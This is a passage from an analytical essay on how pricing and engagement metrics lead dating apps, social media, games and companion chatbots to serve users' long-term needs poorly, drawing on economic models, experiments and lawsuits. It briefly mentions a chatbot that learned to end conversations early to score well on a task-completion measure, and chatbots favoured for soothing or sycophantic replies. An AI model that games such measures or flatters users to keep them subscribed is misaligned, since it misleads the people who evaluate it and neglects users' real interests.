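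An example with invented prices shows how a dating app can profit from delaying suitable matches. Suppose an app has three ordinary users for every sought-after one. A match between two sought-after people is worth $400 to each of them, a match between a sought-after and an ordinary person is worth $200 to each, and a match between two ordinary people is worth $100 to each. Nobody gives up or meets a partner elsewhere. If the company could charge each user as much as she would pay, it would introduce everyone to a partner of the same type in the first month, and collect $400 from each sought-after user and $100 from each ordinary one. But suppose it has to charge everyone $50 a month.

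| | Sought-after users | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each month of meeting someone of the same kind | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Average time to find a partner | 4 months | 2 months |
| Total fees per user | $200 | $100 |
| Total fees if the app matched everyone in the first month | $50 | $50 |

In the remaining months, the app introduces sought-after users to ordinary ones, and the sought-after users turn them down. The company can't delay people any longer than this. A sought-after user who keeps looking expects to pay another $200 for a match worth $400. That leaves her a gain of $200, the same as if she settled for an ordinary partner now, so she would settle if the search took any longer. An ordinary user expects to pay $100 for a match worth $100, and would quit if the search took longer.

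Everyone in this example finds a suitable partner, but later than necessary. If the share of sought-after users were somewhat larger, the company would earn more by getting some of them to settle, so it would cause bad matches as well as delays.

The company can only do any of this if it knows who suits whom. Without data, it can only introduce people at random, and Gieselmann proves that random introductions are almost never the most profitable choice. Better data can therefore make a dating app worse for its users. It can probably make a chatbot worse for its users too, if it lets the company predict which reply will keep a particular user subscribed.

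The company in the example would prefer to charge $400 or $100 at once, and the delay arises because it can't. Gieselmann gives several reasons why real companies might also be unable to charge this way. Apple caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99, many users are reluctant to pay a large sum up front, and a company with many kinds of user can't easily set a price for each. Advertising can also bring in more than even personalised fees would, if it earns enough relative to how much it annoys people.

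Overconfident users give the company another reason to prolong the search. In the model, an ordinary user who believes she is sought-after turns down suitable partners, waits for people who will always refuse her, and keeps paying until she gives up. Like the gym members who expected to exercise more than they did, she underestimates what her subscription will cost. When such users are common enough, the company earns more by letting them search than by matching everyone at once. Gieselmann mentions anecdotal reports that fewer than 10% of Tinder's users bring in a disproportionate share of its revenue, but heavy spenders aren't necessarily overconfident.

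### When couples come back

A company can also profit from relationships that fail. *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a dating app whose users differ in taste but not in desirability, and where couples learn only gradually how well they suit each other. Either partner can end the relationship and pay to return to the app. New users join free, so all the company's income comes from people whose last match didn't work out.

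In this model, the company gains from making the search faster but loses from predicting more accurately who will suit whom. A faster search makes users more willing to leave a mediocre partner and try again. Better predictions have the same effect, but they also keep more couples together, and this second effect is larger. The company therefore has a reason to make dates easy to get and to avoid finding out which couples would be happy. Users might well think the app is good, since it would seldom leave them without a date.

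Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, add that each person on a dating service makes it more useful to the others. A matchmaker may therefore match users less precisely to keep them on the service, partly because their presence attracts new users. Wu and colleagues also find that competing matchmakers choose less effective technology when customers are patient, so competition protects users less reliably than Abeliuk and colleagues' model suggests.

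Wu and colleagues find that greater pricing power leads to worse technology when customers value the service highly. Gieselmann finds that a company matches people as well as it can when it is free to set a separate fee for each kind of user. That freedom differs from the power to charge everybody more, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### When delay doesn't pay

In *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, Wittbrodt (2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that even a company collecting fees only from single users gains nothing by steering them toward unsuitable people, because the steering lowers what they will pay. In the example above, a sought-after user would pay up to $400 for one month of searching, but only $100 a month if she expected to search for four. The company gets at most $400 from her either way, and less from the longer search if she dislikes waiting.

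The company in Wittbrodt's model can't tell which users are sought-after, so it offers two plans at different prices and lets users choose. Filling the cheap plan with bad introductions doesn't help sell the expensive one to sought-after users, because every introduction involves two people. For ordinary users on the cheap plan to have more unsuitable meetings, they must meet more sought-after people, and that makes the cheap plan more tempting to the sought-after users the company wants to charge more.

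This result depends on strong assumptions. Relationships in the model end at random, however well suited the couple, so the company never loses a returning customer by making a good match. The result also requires that ordinary users be willing to accept one another and that the company can't change how often people meet. When Wittbrodt lets the company control the speed of introductions, the company may slow them down on the cheap plan to make the expensive one more attractive, much as some dating apps limit free likes.

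| Model | How the company charges | What happens to couples | What is most profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gieselmann, restricted fees | One fee for everyone, or advertising | They leave for good | Often unsuitable introductions and a longer search |
| Gieselmann, unrestricted fees | A separate fee for each kind of user | They leave for good | The best match at once |
| Antler and colleagues | A fee for coming back | Poor matches break up | A fast search with poor predictions of fit |
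| Wittbrodt | A separate fee for each plan | They break up at random | Suitable introductions, though perhaps slower ones on the cheap plan |

Real dating apps are closer to the less hopeful models in two ways. Most sell a few plans at similar prices to everyone, and well-suited couples presumably last longer than badly suited ones. Competition might make up for this, but Gieselmann cites evidence that users see even Tinder and Bumble as nearly independent products, not as substitutes. The theory therefore tends to support the critics, although none of these models can show how much worse real companies make their matches, if they do at all.

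### What keeps people on a Japanese dating app

Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, studied retention on a Japanese dating app with millions of registered users. For people who logged in during February 2025, they counted matches that month and checked whether each person logged in again in March. Users with few matches were much more likely to leave. The first few matches made the most difference, and each additional match made less.

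Matches may not explain all of this pattern. A person who opened the app twice in February had little chance of matching with anyone and may already have been losing interest. The researchers still use the pattern to predict how much an additional match would raise each user's chance of staying, and they designed an algorithm that uses these predictions to choose whom to recommend.

Suppose that a user's chance of logging in next month is 40% with no matches and 60% with one, and that an eleventh match adds only 1 percentage point. Ken has no matches, and the app can show him either Aiko, who has ten, or Yumi, who has none. He has a 60% chance of matching with Aiko and a 40% chance with Yumi.

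| | Aiko | Yumi |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match with Ken | 60% | 40% |
| Expected gain in Ken's chance of staying | 12 points | 8 points |
| Expected gain in her chance of staying | 0.6 points | 8 points |
| Total | 12.6 points | 16 points |

An algorithm that maximises matches would show Aiko to Ken. Kishimoto and colleagues' algorithm would show him Yumi, because a match would make much more difference to her. Finding the best list takes too much computing when there are many possible recommendations and several places on the screen, so the algorithm gives each candidate an approximate score that reflects this difference and ranks them by it.

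In simulations with invented users, the new algorithm kept more people on the app than the other algorithms did, while producing only about 70% as many matches as the one that maximised matches. Maximising matches kept hardly more people than random recommendations, because most of the extra matches went to users who already had plenty. An algorithm designed to share exposure fairly also kept fewer people than the new one, because some users need more matches than others before they are content to stay. In simulations based on the Japanese app's data, where matches were rare, the new algorithm again kept the most users. The researchers didn't test it on the live app.

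These results support the companies' argument in one respect. A company that counted only matches would neglect people like Yumi, and tracking who leaves would correct that. A dating app guided by retention could be better for someone nobody has noticed in a month.

But a match on this app means only that two people have liked each other's profiles. They may never exchange a message, let alone meet. If Ken and Yumi match on February 10, fall in love and delete the app by the end of the month, they will appear in the data as two lost users. If they instead exchange three dull messages and are still scrolling through profiles in March, they will count as retained. The algorithm therefore rewards the hope of finding a partner, and the researchers have no measure of whether anyone found one.

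### Hinge, the app "designed to be deleted"

Hinge, a dating app owned by Match Group, advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". Gieselmann notes that Hinge also claims to use the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which pairs people so that no two would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. That is an ambitious standard for an app that can only recommend people to each other.

Hinge also measures something closer to success than a mutual like. Since 2018, its "We Met" feature has asked users whether they went on a date with a match and whether they would like to see that person again. A good first date may not lead to a relationship, and people who have deleted the app can't answer. But unlike counts of matches or logins, the answers can distinguish matches that led to a date from those that ended after a few messages.

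Hinge has kept growing while promising users that they will end up deleting the app. Match Group reported that Hinge's revenue rose 39% in 2024, from about $396 million to $550 million. People become single every day, and couples who met on Hinge may recommend it to their single friends. Similar recommendations could make up for the customers that the resolving chatbot in the earlier example lost by helping them.

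But Hinge's revenue growth doesn't show whether its users find partners more often than other people do, since higher prices, new markets or good advertising could also have caused it. It also doesn't show how many subscribers left with a partner and how many gave up.

Match Group as a whole has done less well. Its revenue fell by 1.2% to $853.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to StockStory's *MTCH Q2 Deep Dive* (2026), and its number of paying users fell, according to StockStory's report on the third quarter. If the company has been trying to profit by keeping users single, it isn't succeeding very well at present. But the fall in subscribers is hard to interpret, because people may cancel when they find a partner or when they give up on the app.

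### The lawsuit against Match Group

Six users sued Match Group in a federal court in California on Valentine's Day 2024 and asked to represent other users. As Ortutay (2024) reports in *Dateless?*, they accused the company of designing Tinder, Hinge and its other apps to be addictive. According to their complaint, game-like features "lock users into a perpetual pay-to-play loop", and Match deliberately makes the rewards elusive so that people buy ever more expensive subscriptions. They also allege that notifications exploit people's fear of missing a possible partner.

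Match Group called the claims "preposterous" and argued that the users had agreed to arbitration when they opened their accounts, according to Law360's *Oksayan et al v. MatchGroup, Inc*. It also said that countless people had begun relationships through its apps and then deleted the apps, Top Class Actions reports. That would show that the apps can work, but not that they work as quickly as they could. In the example with the $50 fee, the company profits from the delay even though everybody finds a suitable partner and deletes the app.

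The court never decided who was right. In December 2024, Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* reported that the users would have to bring their claims individually before an arbitrator, although they had argued that the arbitration agreement was unconscionable. The court case ended a year later, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025). The users lost the chance to have a court examine their accusation in public, so the outcome is no evidence that the apps are harmless.

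### Whether apps withhold good matches

Neither the lawsuit nor the research described here provides direct evidence that a dating app has withheld good matches. The users who sued alleged something similar, and the models show when withholding good matches would be profitable. Kishimoto and colleagues' algorithm would sometimes show a user a less likely match to keep someone else on the app. However, they tested it only in simulations, and a less likely match may be just as good a partner.

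Direct evidence would have to come from inside a company. Researchers would need to see how well the company expected each pair of users to get on, and whether it held back promising matches when one of the two users was likely to cancel. An A/B test judged only on renewals could also favour worse matches without anyone planning it, just as such a test favoured the reassuring chatbot at Ruth's company.

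Evidence on how couples fare is mixed. Gieselmann cites a 2010 study in which matches on a dating site were close to the best available, but its data predate the large apps. She also cites a 2024 study in which people who had met their spouse online were less satisfied with their marriages than those who had met offline. Bad recommendations could explain that, but so could differences between people who date online and people who don't. Online dating has become the most common way to meet a partner, so the apps do help many people find one.

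### What carries over to chatbots

The part of the theory about prices applies most directly to chatbots. Ruth's chatbot company charges a flat fee of $10 a month, so it is in the same position as the dating company that has to charge everyone $50 a month.

Some of the reasons dating apps have for holding on to users apply less to chatbots. Each single person who leaves a dating app makes it less useful to the rest. Ruth's chatbot works as well for her with a thousand users as with a million, so the network effects in Wu and colleagues' model give its maker little reason to keep her. A chatbot company also has no pool of potential friends to withhold. Its chatbot may or may not suggest that Ruth join a choir, but it can't tell her who she would meet there, and she can find the choir without it.

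The largest difference between dating apps and chatbots is that only a chatbot can take the place of a partner or friend. Someone who has spent six months on a dating app without success knows she is still single. The app has to keep her hopeful, and in Gieselmann's model it has to introduce her to a suitable partner often enough to make the fee worth paying, which limits how badly the company can treat her.

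A companion chatbot has no such limit, because it provides some of the company the user was looking for. Suppose an evening conversation makes Ruth feel better, and she values a month of these conversations at $12. She will pay $10 a month for them even if she never makes a friend and no longer expects to. She may also stop looking for friends, whereas few people stop looking for a partner while still paying for a dating app.

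A dating app has failed its user if it never finds her a partner, so the company can judge it by whether two people met. A chatbot company has no test that simple, because a chatbot that never finds a friend for a housebound user with no better company may not have failed her.

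## What social media and games show

Unlike a dating app, which has clearly succeeded when two people meet and stay together, a social media feed or a video game has no clear point of success, and in that respect it is closer to a chatbot. More than 5 billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day, and economists have tested whether users want to spend that much time on it. Game researchers have worked out in some detail what makes players quit.

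### Whether heavy use proves value

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether the time people freely spend on something shows that they value it. The experiment measured how much time people would choose to spend if they decided in advance. The paper calls a product addictive if using it today raises later use and people plan to use it less but fail to.

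In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

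To test for self-control, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits that took effect the next day. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants would pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who would pay to limit their time on apps like Instagram evidently don't want all of that time.

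From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. The researchers had guided people through choosing their limits, so a tool that people had to find in a settings menu would probably have less effect. The experiment also predates much of the growth in short videos, which may be harder to stop watching.

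A product can be valuable even if people use it more than they want to. Allcott and colleagues estimate that poor self-control costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, but they cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans from $50 billion to over $300 billion of value a year.

Trials in which people give up a platform have found small benefits. In a 2020 trial, Allcott and colleagues found that four weeks without Facebook raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. In a 2025 trial, five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations. But Newport notes in *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* that people who left Facebook also spent 15% less time reading online news and answered questions about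 recent events less accurately.

### Paying for everyone to leave

People can also value a product highly and still wish it didn't exist. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students had reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out their choices with real money.

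| Four-week break | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student leaves, and the researchers have asked the other participants to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university leave, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These are averages. In the last case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. The most common reason they gave for still using the apps was fear of missing out. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, the students wanted to keep them, so they weren't simply hostile to technology.

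The sample probably overstates how common this is. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in a study that might cut off their accounts, and people who dislike an app may be more willing to agree. Even so, many people who would refuse $40 to quit TikTok while others stayed would be glad if it disappeared, so neither use nor willingness to pay is enough to show whether a product is good for its users.

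This trap probably affects few users of companion chatbots. A student who leaves TikTok no longer knows what her friends are laughing about, but Ruth could cancel her chatbot without missing anything her colleagues were doing. General assistants might be different, because a worker whose colleagues all use ChatGPT could fall behind without it.

### Impulse and considered preference

A company can misread heavy use even if it only wants to make its users happy, according to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare the company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of chips when the guest who ate them was hoping he would take the bowl away.

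Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. Each post or video has a chance *p* of appealing to her impulsive self, in which case she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise her considered self decides whether to continue. After each item there is a chance *q* that she is still interested. While she is, each item is worth *v* to her considered self. Each item also takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere.

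On average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items. Once she has had enough, she continues on impulse through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, getting nothing from them and losing *W* on each. The session therefore lasts 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and its net value to her is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*). If *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, she gains 1 from each item she wants and loses 1 on each item she doesn't want.

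| Version of the feed | Items she wants | Items added by impulse | Session length | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More tempting | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Much more tempting | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 10 | 11 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

The company can measure a session but not its value to the user. It can't distinguish the more interesting feed from the more tempting one, because both produce sessions of 14 items, and an A/B test would favour the much more tempting feed over either. If the company kept making the feed more tempting, engagement would rise steadily until the user quit. Just before quitting, she would gain nothing from her visits, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms.

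In this model, the considered self foresees the downsides of a visit and stays away if they outweigh the benefits. Real users seem less careful. Allcott and colleagues found that participants consistently underestimated their own future use, so some people may keep visiting a feed that leaves them worse off.

A chatbot can lengthen a session by offering more of what the user wants or by making it harder to stop. If Ruth's chatbot describes three choirs and she asks about each, the conversation is longer because she wants more of it. If the chatbot ends every message with a question, the conversation may be longer because answering is easier than stopping. Kleinberg and colleagues think online platforms differ from the party host because platforms can choose from an enormous range of content, almost as if the host could engineer each chip. A chatbot comes even closer to engineering each chip,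 since it writes every reply for one person.

### Whether ranking by engagement serves users

Most large platforms decide what to show mainly by predicting what each user will click on, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's engagement-based algorithm gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the ten posts the algorithm would have shown first to each of 806 American users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated the posts from both sets in random order.

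Overall, people wanted the algorithm's posts slightly more than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political posts less, by 0.18, and those posts were much angrier. The algorithm had a far larger effect on use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a long-running Twitter experiment in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. A large increase in use can evidently come with only a slight increase in how much people say they want the posts they see.

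Milli and colleagues also assembled a feed from the ten posts that each person most wanted to see. These posts were happier and less angry than those the algorithm chose, but much of the reduction in anger came from leaving out posts by people with opposing politics. Users' stated preferences can therefore also favour agreement, as they did when people rated sycophantic chatbots more highly.

A separate audit of Twitter also found that its algorithm favoured emotional posts. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users mostly chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the users became no less hostile to their political opponents. They also saw a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. Ranking by engagement may have made the feeds more absorbing without changing users'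 attitudes much, though such trials can't detect effects on what everybody else posts.

### When a longer test gives the opposite answer

Cunningham and colleagues drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, who said that tests of new features typically last one or two weeks. In some longer tests, the early result reversed. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality controls, such as those that rank clickbait lower. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

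YouTube found that when it demoted trashy or tabloid-style videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group.

Notifications may work similarly. Instagram used to send the notifications it predicted people would click, but some of those people may have been about to open the app anyway. According to Meta (2022), Instagram began favouring notifications that caused additional activity, and it sent substantially fewer without engagement falling. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) acknowledges that models trained on clicks and time spent can still make notifications feel spammy, which makes people more likely to turn them off. A companion app that messages its users all day could be annoying them while gaining very little extra use.

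These results support the chatbot companies' argument that gimmicks eventually lose customers. They also cast doubt on short tests like the seven-day ones Meta used for its AI characters, since even a month was too short at Facebook.

However, a longer test won't help a chatbot that resolves its users' needs. In the A/B test at Ruth's company, 900 of the 1,000 subscribers with the reassuring version remained after one month, compared with 800 of the 1,000 with the version that suggested calling a friend. If the same rates continued, 531 and 262 would remain after six months. The longer test would count more people who left annoyed, but also more who left because they no longer needed the chatbot.

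Surveys of users' well-being can easily miss the effects of changes to ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes usually move broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after one large change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being from a group that had kept the old version. Effects confined to a few vulnerable users are even harder to detect.

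### The 2026 trials

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues note that the case, brought on behalf of a young woman known as K.G.M., was the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. The verdict came a day after one in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

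Both companies contest the Los Angeles verdict. A judge refused to overturn it in June, MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and the companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Another trial of Meta began in August, with as much as $1 trillion in damages at stake, writes Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*

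Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accuses Meta of putting growth metrics ahead of users' safety, but it also warns people who welcomed the verdicts to consider what they are supporting.

A jury's finding about one young woman is poor evidence of what happens to most users. Documents from inside the companies are more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues cite several that predate these trials. Meta's leadership knew by 2018 that people don't always like the content they engage with. In a post that year, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it.

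Another document, which Massachusetts quoted in a 2023 lawsuit, concerns a setting that hides the number of likes on a post. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Continued use of a feature is therefore weak evidence that people would have chosen it themselves.

Allcott and colleagues propose that lawmakers and courts distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. People use an addictive feature in the moment but would remove it if they could choose in advance, whereas they would happily keep an engaging one. Both kinds increase time spent, and the researchers say too little work has tried to tell them apart.

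### Choosing opponents to keep players from quitting

In many online games the company decides who plays whom, usually by pairing people of similar skill. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed in *EOMM* to choose opponents instead to minimise the number of players who quit. Several of them worked at the game company Electronic Arts, and they had data on 36.9 million matches in one of its games.

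The risk that a player would stop for at least a week depended on recent results. It was 5.1% after three straight losses and 3.7% after three straight wins, but only about 2.7% after two losses followed by a win. Relief after frustration seems to have kept people playing better than constant success did. (Players who carry on after two losses may also be keener to begin with.)

Suppose four players are waiting to be paired for a game. Ana has been losing, and has a 50% chance of quitting if she loses again but only a 10% chance if she wins. Ben, Carl and Dee each have a 10% chance of quitting, win or lose. Ben is as good as Ana, while Carl and Dee are much weaker. Ana would beat Ben half the time, which gives her a 30% chance of quitting. She would beat Carl nine times in ten, which lowers it to 14%. Pairing her with Ben would be fairer, but a company that wants to keep its players will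 pair her with Carl and let him take the likely loss, since he is unlikely to quit over it.

Chen and colleagues' method makes this calculation for every possible pair and picks the set of matches with the lowest total risk. In simulations, it kept 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill, which is a modest gain. Players counted as retained if they played again within eight hours. The simulated players quit according to the same predictions used to pair them, which real players might not do.

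A newer study, described in INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), found larger gains. In an analysis of 5.4 million games on the chess site Lichess, planning opponents over several games raised engagement by 4% to 6% compared with matching by skill.

Tests on live games give more support to fair matches. According to *Call of Duty* (2024), the shooting game's team allowed wider skill gaps in matches for some North American players. Of these players, 80% became more likely to quit mid-match, and the return rate among 90% of them was lower than in the control group. Matching more strictly by skill had the opposite effect, but the team didn't adopt it for everyone because the best players had a worse experience. *CUPID* (2024) reports another live test, in which a system designed to make team battles fairer and give players positions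 they liked also raised engagement.

The Call of Duty team published these results while defending its system to players, so it had a reason to choose flattering ones. Still, they show a company learning from retention that its customers disliked losing badly. The live tests compared fair matches with less fair ones. They didn't test opponents chosen to prevent quitting, so they don't contradict the simulations.

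### Streaks and paid random rewards

A daily streak counts how many days in a row someone has opened an app, and resets to zero if they miss one. On day 100, a user with a 99-day streak may open the app just to keep it, even if nothing in it interests them. Rauh and colleagues found daily rewards in several companion apps. These rewards work in a similar way, but users usually lose less by missing a day.

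Some games sell random rewards, often called loot boxes. If a $2 box has a 1% chance of containing the sword a player wants, she will need 100 boxes on average, for $200. But 37% of people who buy 100 boxes still won't have the sword (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and their next box is no more likely to contain it than their first.

Selling this way can make a company depend on a few customers. Suppose 950 of a game's 1,000 players spend nothing in a month, 40 spend $10 each and 10 spend $500 each. The last ten provide 93% of the $5,400 in revenue. The sales figures won't show whether those ten are wealthy enthusiasts or people who can't stop spending. *Experimentation in Gaming* (2025), a guide for game companies, warns that players prone to overspending on lotteries may end up unhappy and play less, so a company that relies on them risks losing long-term revenue in exchange for short-term spikes.

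A flat fee protects chatbot users from this, since Ruth can't spend more than $10 a month however attached she becomes. In-app purchases remove that limit. A companion app that sold surprise gifts or random new outfits for its characters could come to depend on spending by a few very lonely people, even if most of its users paid nothing and were content.

### Cravings, existing needs and enjoyment

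A product can keep people using it by creating a craving, by exploiting a need they already have, or simply by being enjoyable. The remedy depends on which of these is the reason.

If a product creates the craving for it, people should want it less after a break and should welcome help in using it less. Allcott and colleagues found that both were true of social media. Chatbots may have some of this effect, since people in the four-week British trial felt sadder each week when their conversations ended. A better test would be to offer chatbot users a nightly limit, as Allcott and colleagues did for social media, and count how many set one.

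If a need existed before a product, removing the product doesn't remove the need. The students who kept TikTok for fear of being left out had that fear partly because everyone else was on the app. Loneliness usually has causes other than the product, and the year-long survey by Folk and Dunn gives better evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make them lonely. So when lonely people use companion chatbots, the need seems mainly to have existed already. A nightly limit might give Ruth time for choir practice, but it would leave a housebound user alone for longer.

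Many people like the products they use. Poor self-control explained almost none of the use by about a fifth of participants in the social media experiment, and most Call of Duty players stayed longer when their matches were closer. People who write adventures with a Character.AI character are probably like these users. Someone who plans a trip with ChatGPT is more like the students who wanted map apps to keep existing.

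How much a company gains from unwanted use depends on how it charges. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter have all made most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer than they meant to. Suppose a companion chatbot caused 48 minutes of unwanted use a day, the amount Allcott and colleagues estimated for social media, or 24 hours a month. Advertising at 15 cents an hour would bring in $3.60 for those hours. Under a flat fee, they would bring in nothing and cost $4.80 to compute, at the 20 cents an hour assumed earlier. The evidence from social media therefore applies better to companion chatbots funded by advertising than to those funded by subscriptions.

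## Measures and payments that would reward meeting the need

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test in which a bug gave some users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, very poor results. Those users each typed over 10% more distinct queries because they had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because they clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were so bad. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so a team that took those goals literally would have kept the bug.

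### Why Bing counted visits instead of searches

Kohavi and colleagues express the number of queries in a month as users times sessions per user times queries per session. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. If 1,000 people have ten sessions each and type two queries per session, Bing gets 20,000 queries. If the results get worse and people need 2.2 queries per session, it gets 22,000.

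In an experiment, the company decides how many people see each version, so the number of users can't show which version is better. Queries per session should usually fall when results improve, but they also fall when people give up. The team therefore chose sessions per user as the main number to raise, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a later book on such experiments, reports that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures.

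Counting sessions works for a search engine because people never run out of things to look up. Someone who finds a plumber on Monday may want a bus timetable on Tuesday. It gives the wrong answer for Ruth's loneliness because the count is higher in the March when she stays lonely. Counting sessions exposes a product that wastes people's time within a visit, but it rewards meeting a need only if satisfied people have another reason to visit.

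Kohavi and colleagues recommend lifetime value as the general guide for choosing a measure. That doesn't help here either, because lifetime value favoured the soothing chatbot over the one that resolved the user's problem.

### Scoring the two chatbots

The table scores the two imaginary chatbots on measures a company might use.

| Measure | Soothing chatbot | Resolving chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of conversation per user each month | 60 | 10 |
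| Subscribers who stay from one month to the next | 90% | 80% |
| Share of departures that happen because the need has gone | 20% | 75% |
| Of 1,000 new subscribers, number who leave with the need gone within six months | 94 | 553 |

The soothing chatbot does better on hours and retention, and the resolving one does better on the other two measures. The last row is the share of departures due to resolution multiplied by the share of subscribers who have left within six months. For the resolving chatbot, this is 0.75 × (1 − 0.8⁶), or about 0.553.

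The share of departures is the easier of the two measures to manipulate. If the soothing chatbot's maker hid the cancel button and so cut dissatisfied departures from 8% to 2% a month, the share would rise from 20% to 50%, even though users' needs would end no faster. The number who leave with the need gone within six months would rise only from 94 to 109. A company should therefore measure resolved needs as a share of everyone who joined, including people who are still subscribed.

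To fill in either row, it first has to find out whose need has gone.

### Task completion

OpenAI's stated test, whether users leave having done what they came for, measures task completion and rewards a chatbot for helping quickly. The company can ask users whether their problem is solved, or use a language model to assess the conversation.

This would work well enough if Ruth asked for a list of choirs, but it works badly when she writes that it has been a long day, because she hasn't set a task. A model that had to name one anyway might write "wanted comfort", and the soothing chatbot would complete that task every night. A company could also raise its score by steering people toward small, easy requests or by ending conversations early, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye. The measure also intrudes considerably on privacy, because software has to read very personal conversations,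 though the company need only keep a yes or no from each.

### Asking again weeks later

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term well-being. Days or weeks after a conversation, people who opted in would answer questions about, for example, regret or progress toward a goal. Researchers could also use existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Anderson and colleagues would use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers had validated them.

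In one example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the chatbot tells her that the other person is probably just busy. That reply is reasonable once, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time will never penalise it. After several weeks of such replies, she may wish she had faced the truth sooner.

Training on such outcomes takes a lot of resources. The least demanding approach is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping a person tolerate uncertainty. A company could also train a model to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it. The most demanding approach is to wait for the real outcomes and compare whole conversations. The first two approaches still need real outcomes at some point, to check whether the scores or predictions match them.

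The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot helped 400 of its 1,000 users. If 10% of the people it helped and 30% of the others answered, only 18% of answers would come from people it helped. If those response rates were reversed, the figure would be 67%. Ruth might well ignore an email from an app she no longer uses. Paying a small random sample to reply would reduce the problem.

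A company that wanted a flattering result could survey only current subscribers, or send the questions just after a pleasant chat. Asking about regret can also miss users whom the chatbot has served badly. A user whose chatbot has told her for a month that she was right to fall out with her sister may not regret the quarrel.

Anderson and colleagues address the objection that delayed surveys are too noisy and too intrusive. The surveys require the company to link what a user confided to what happened to her later, and many users would not want it to know that much. Anderson and colleagues answer that participation should be voluntary and the data minimal, and that companies already optimise for engagement without anyone auditing the long-term effects.

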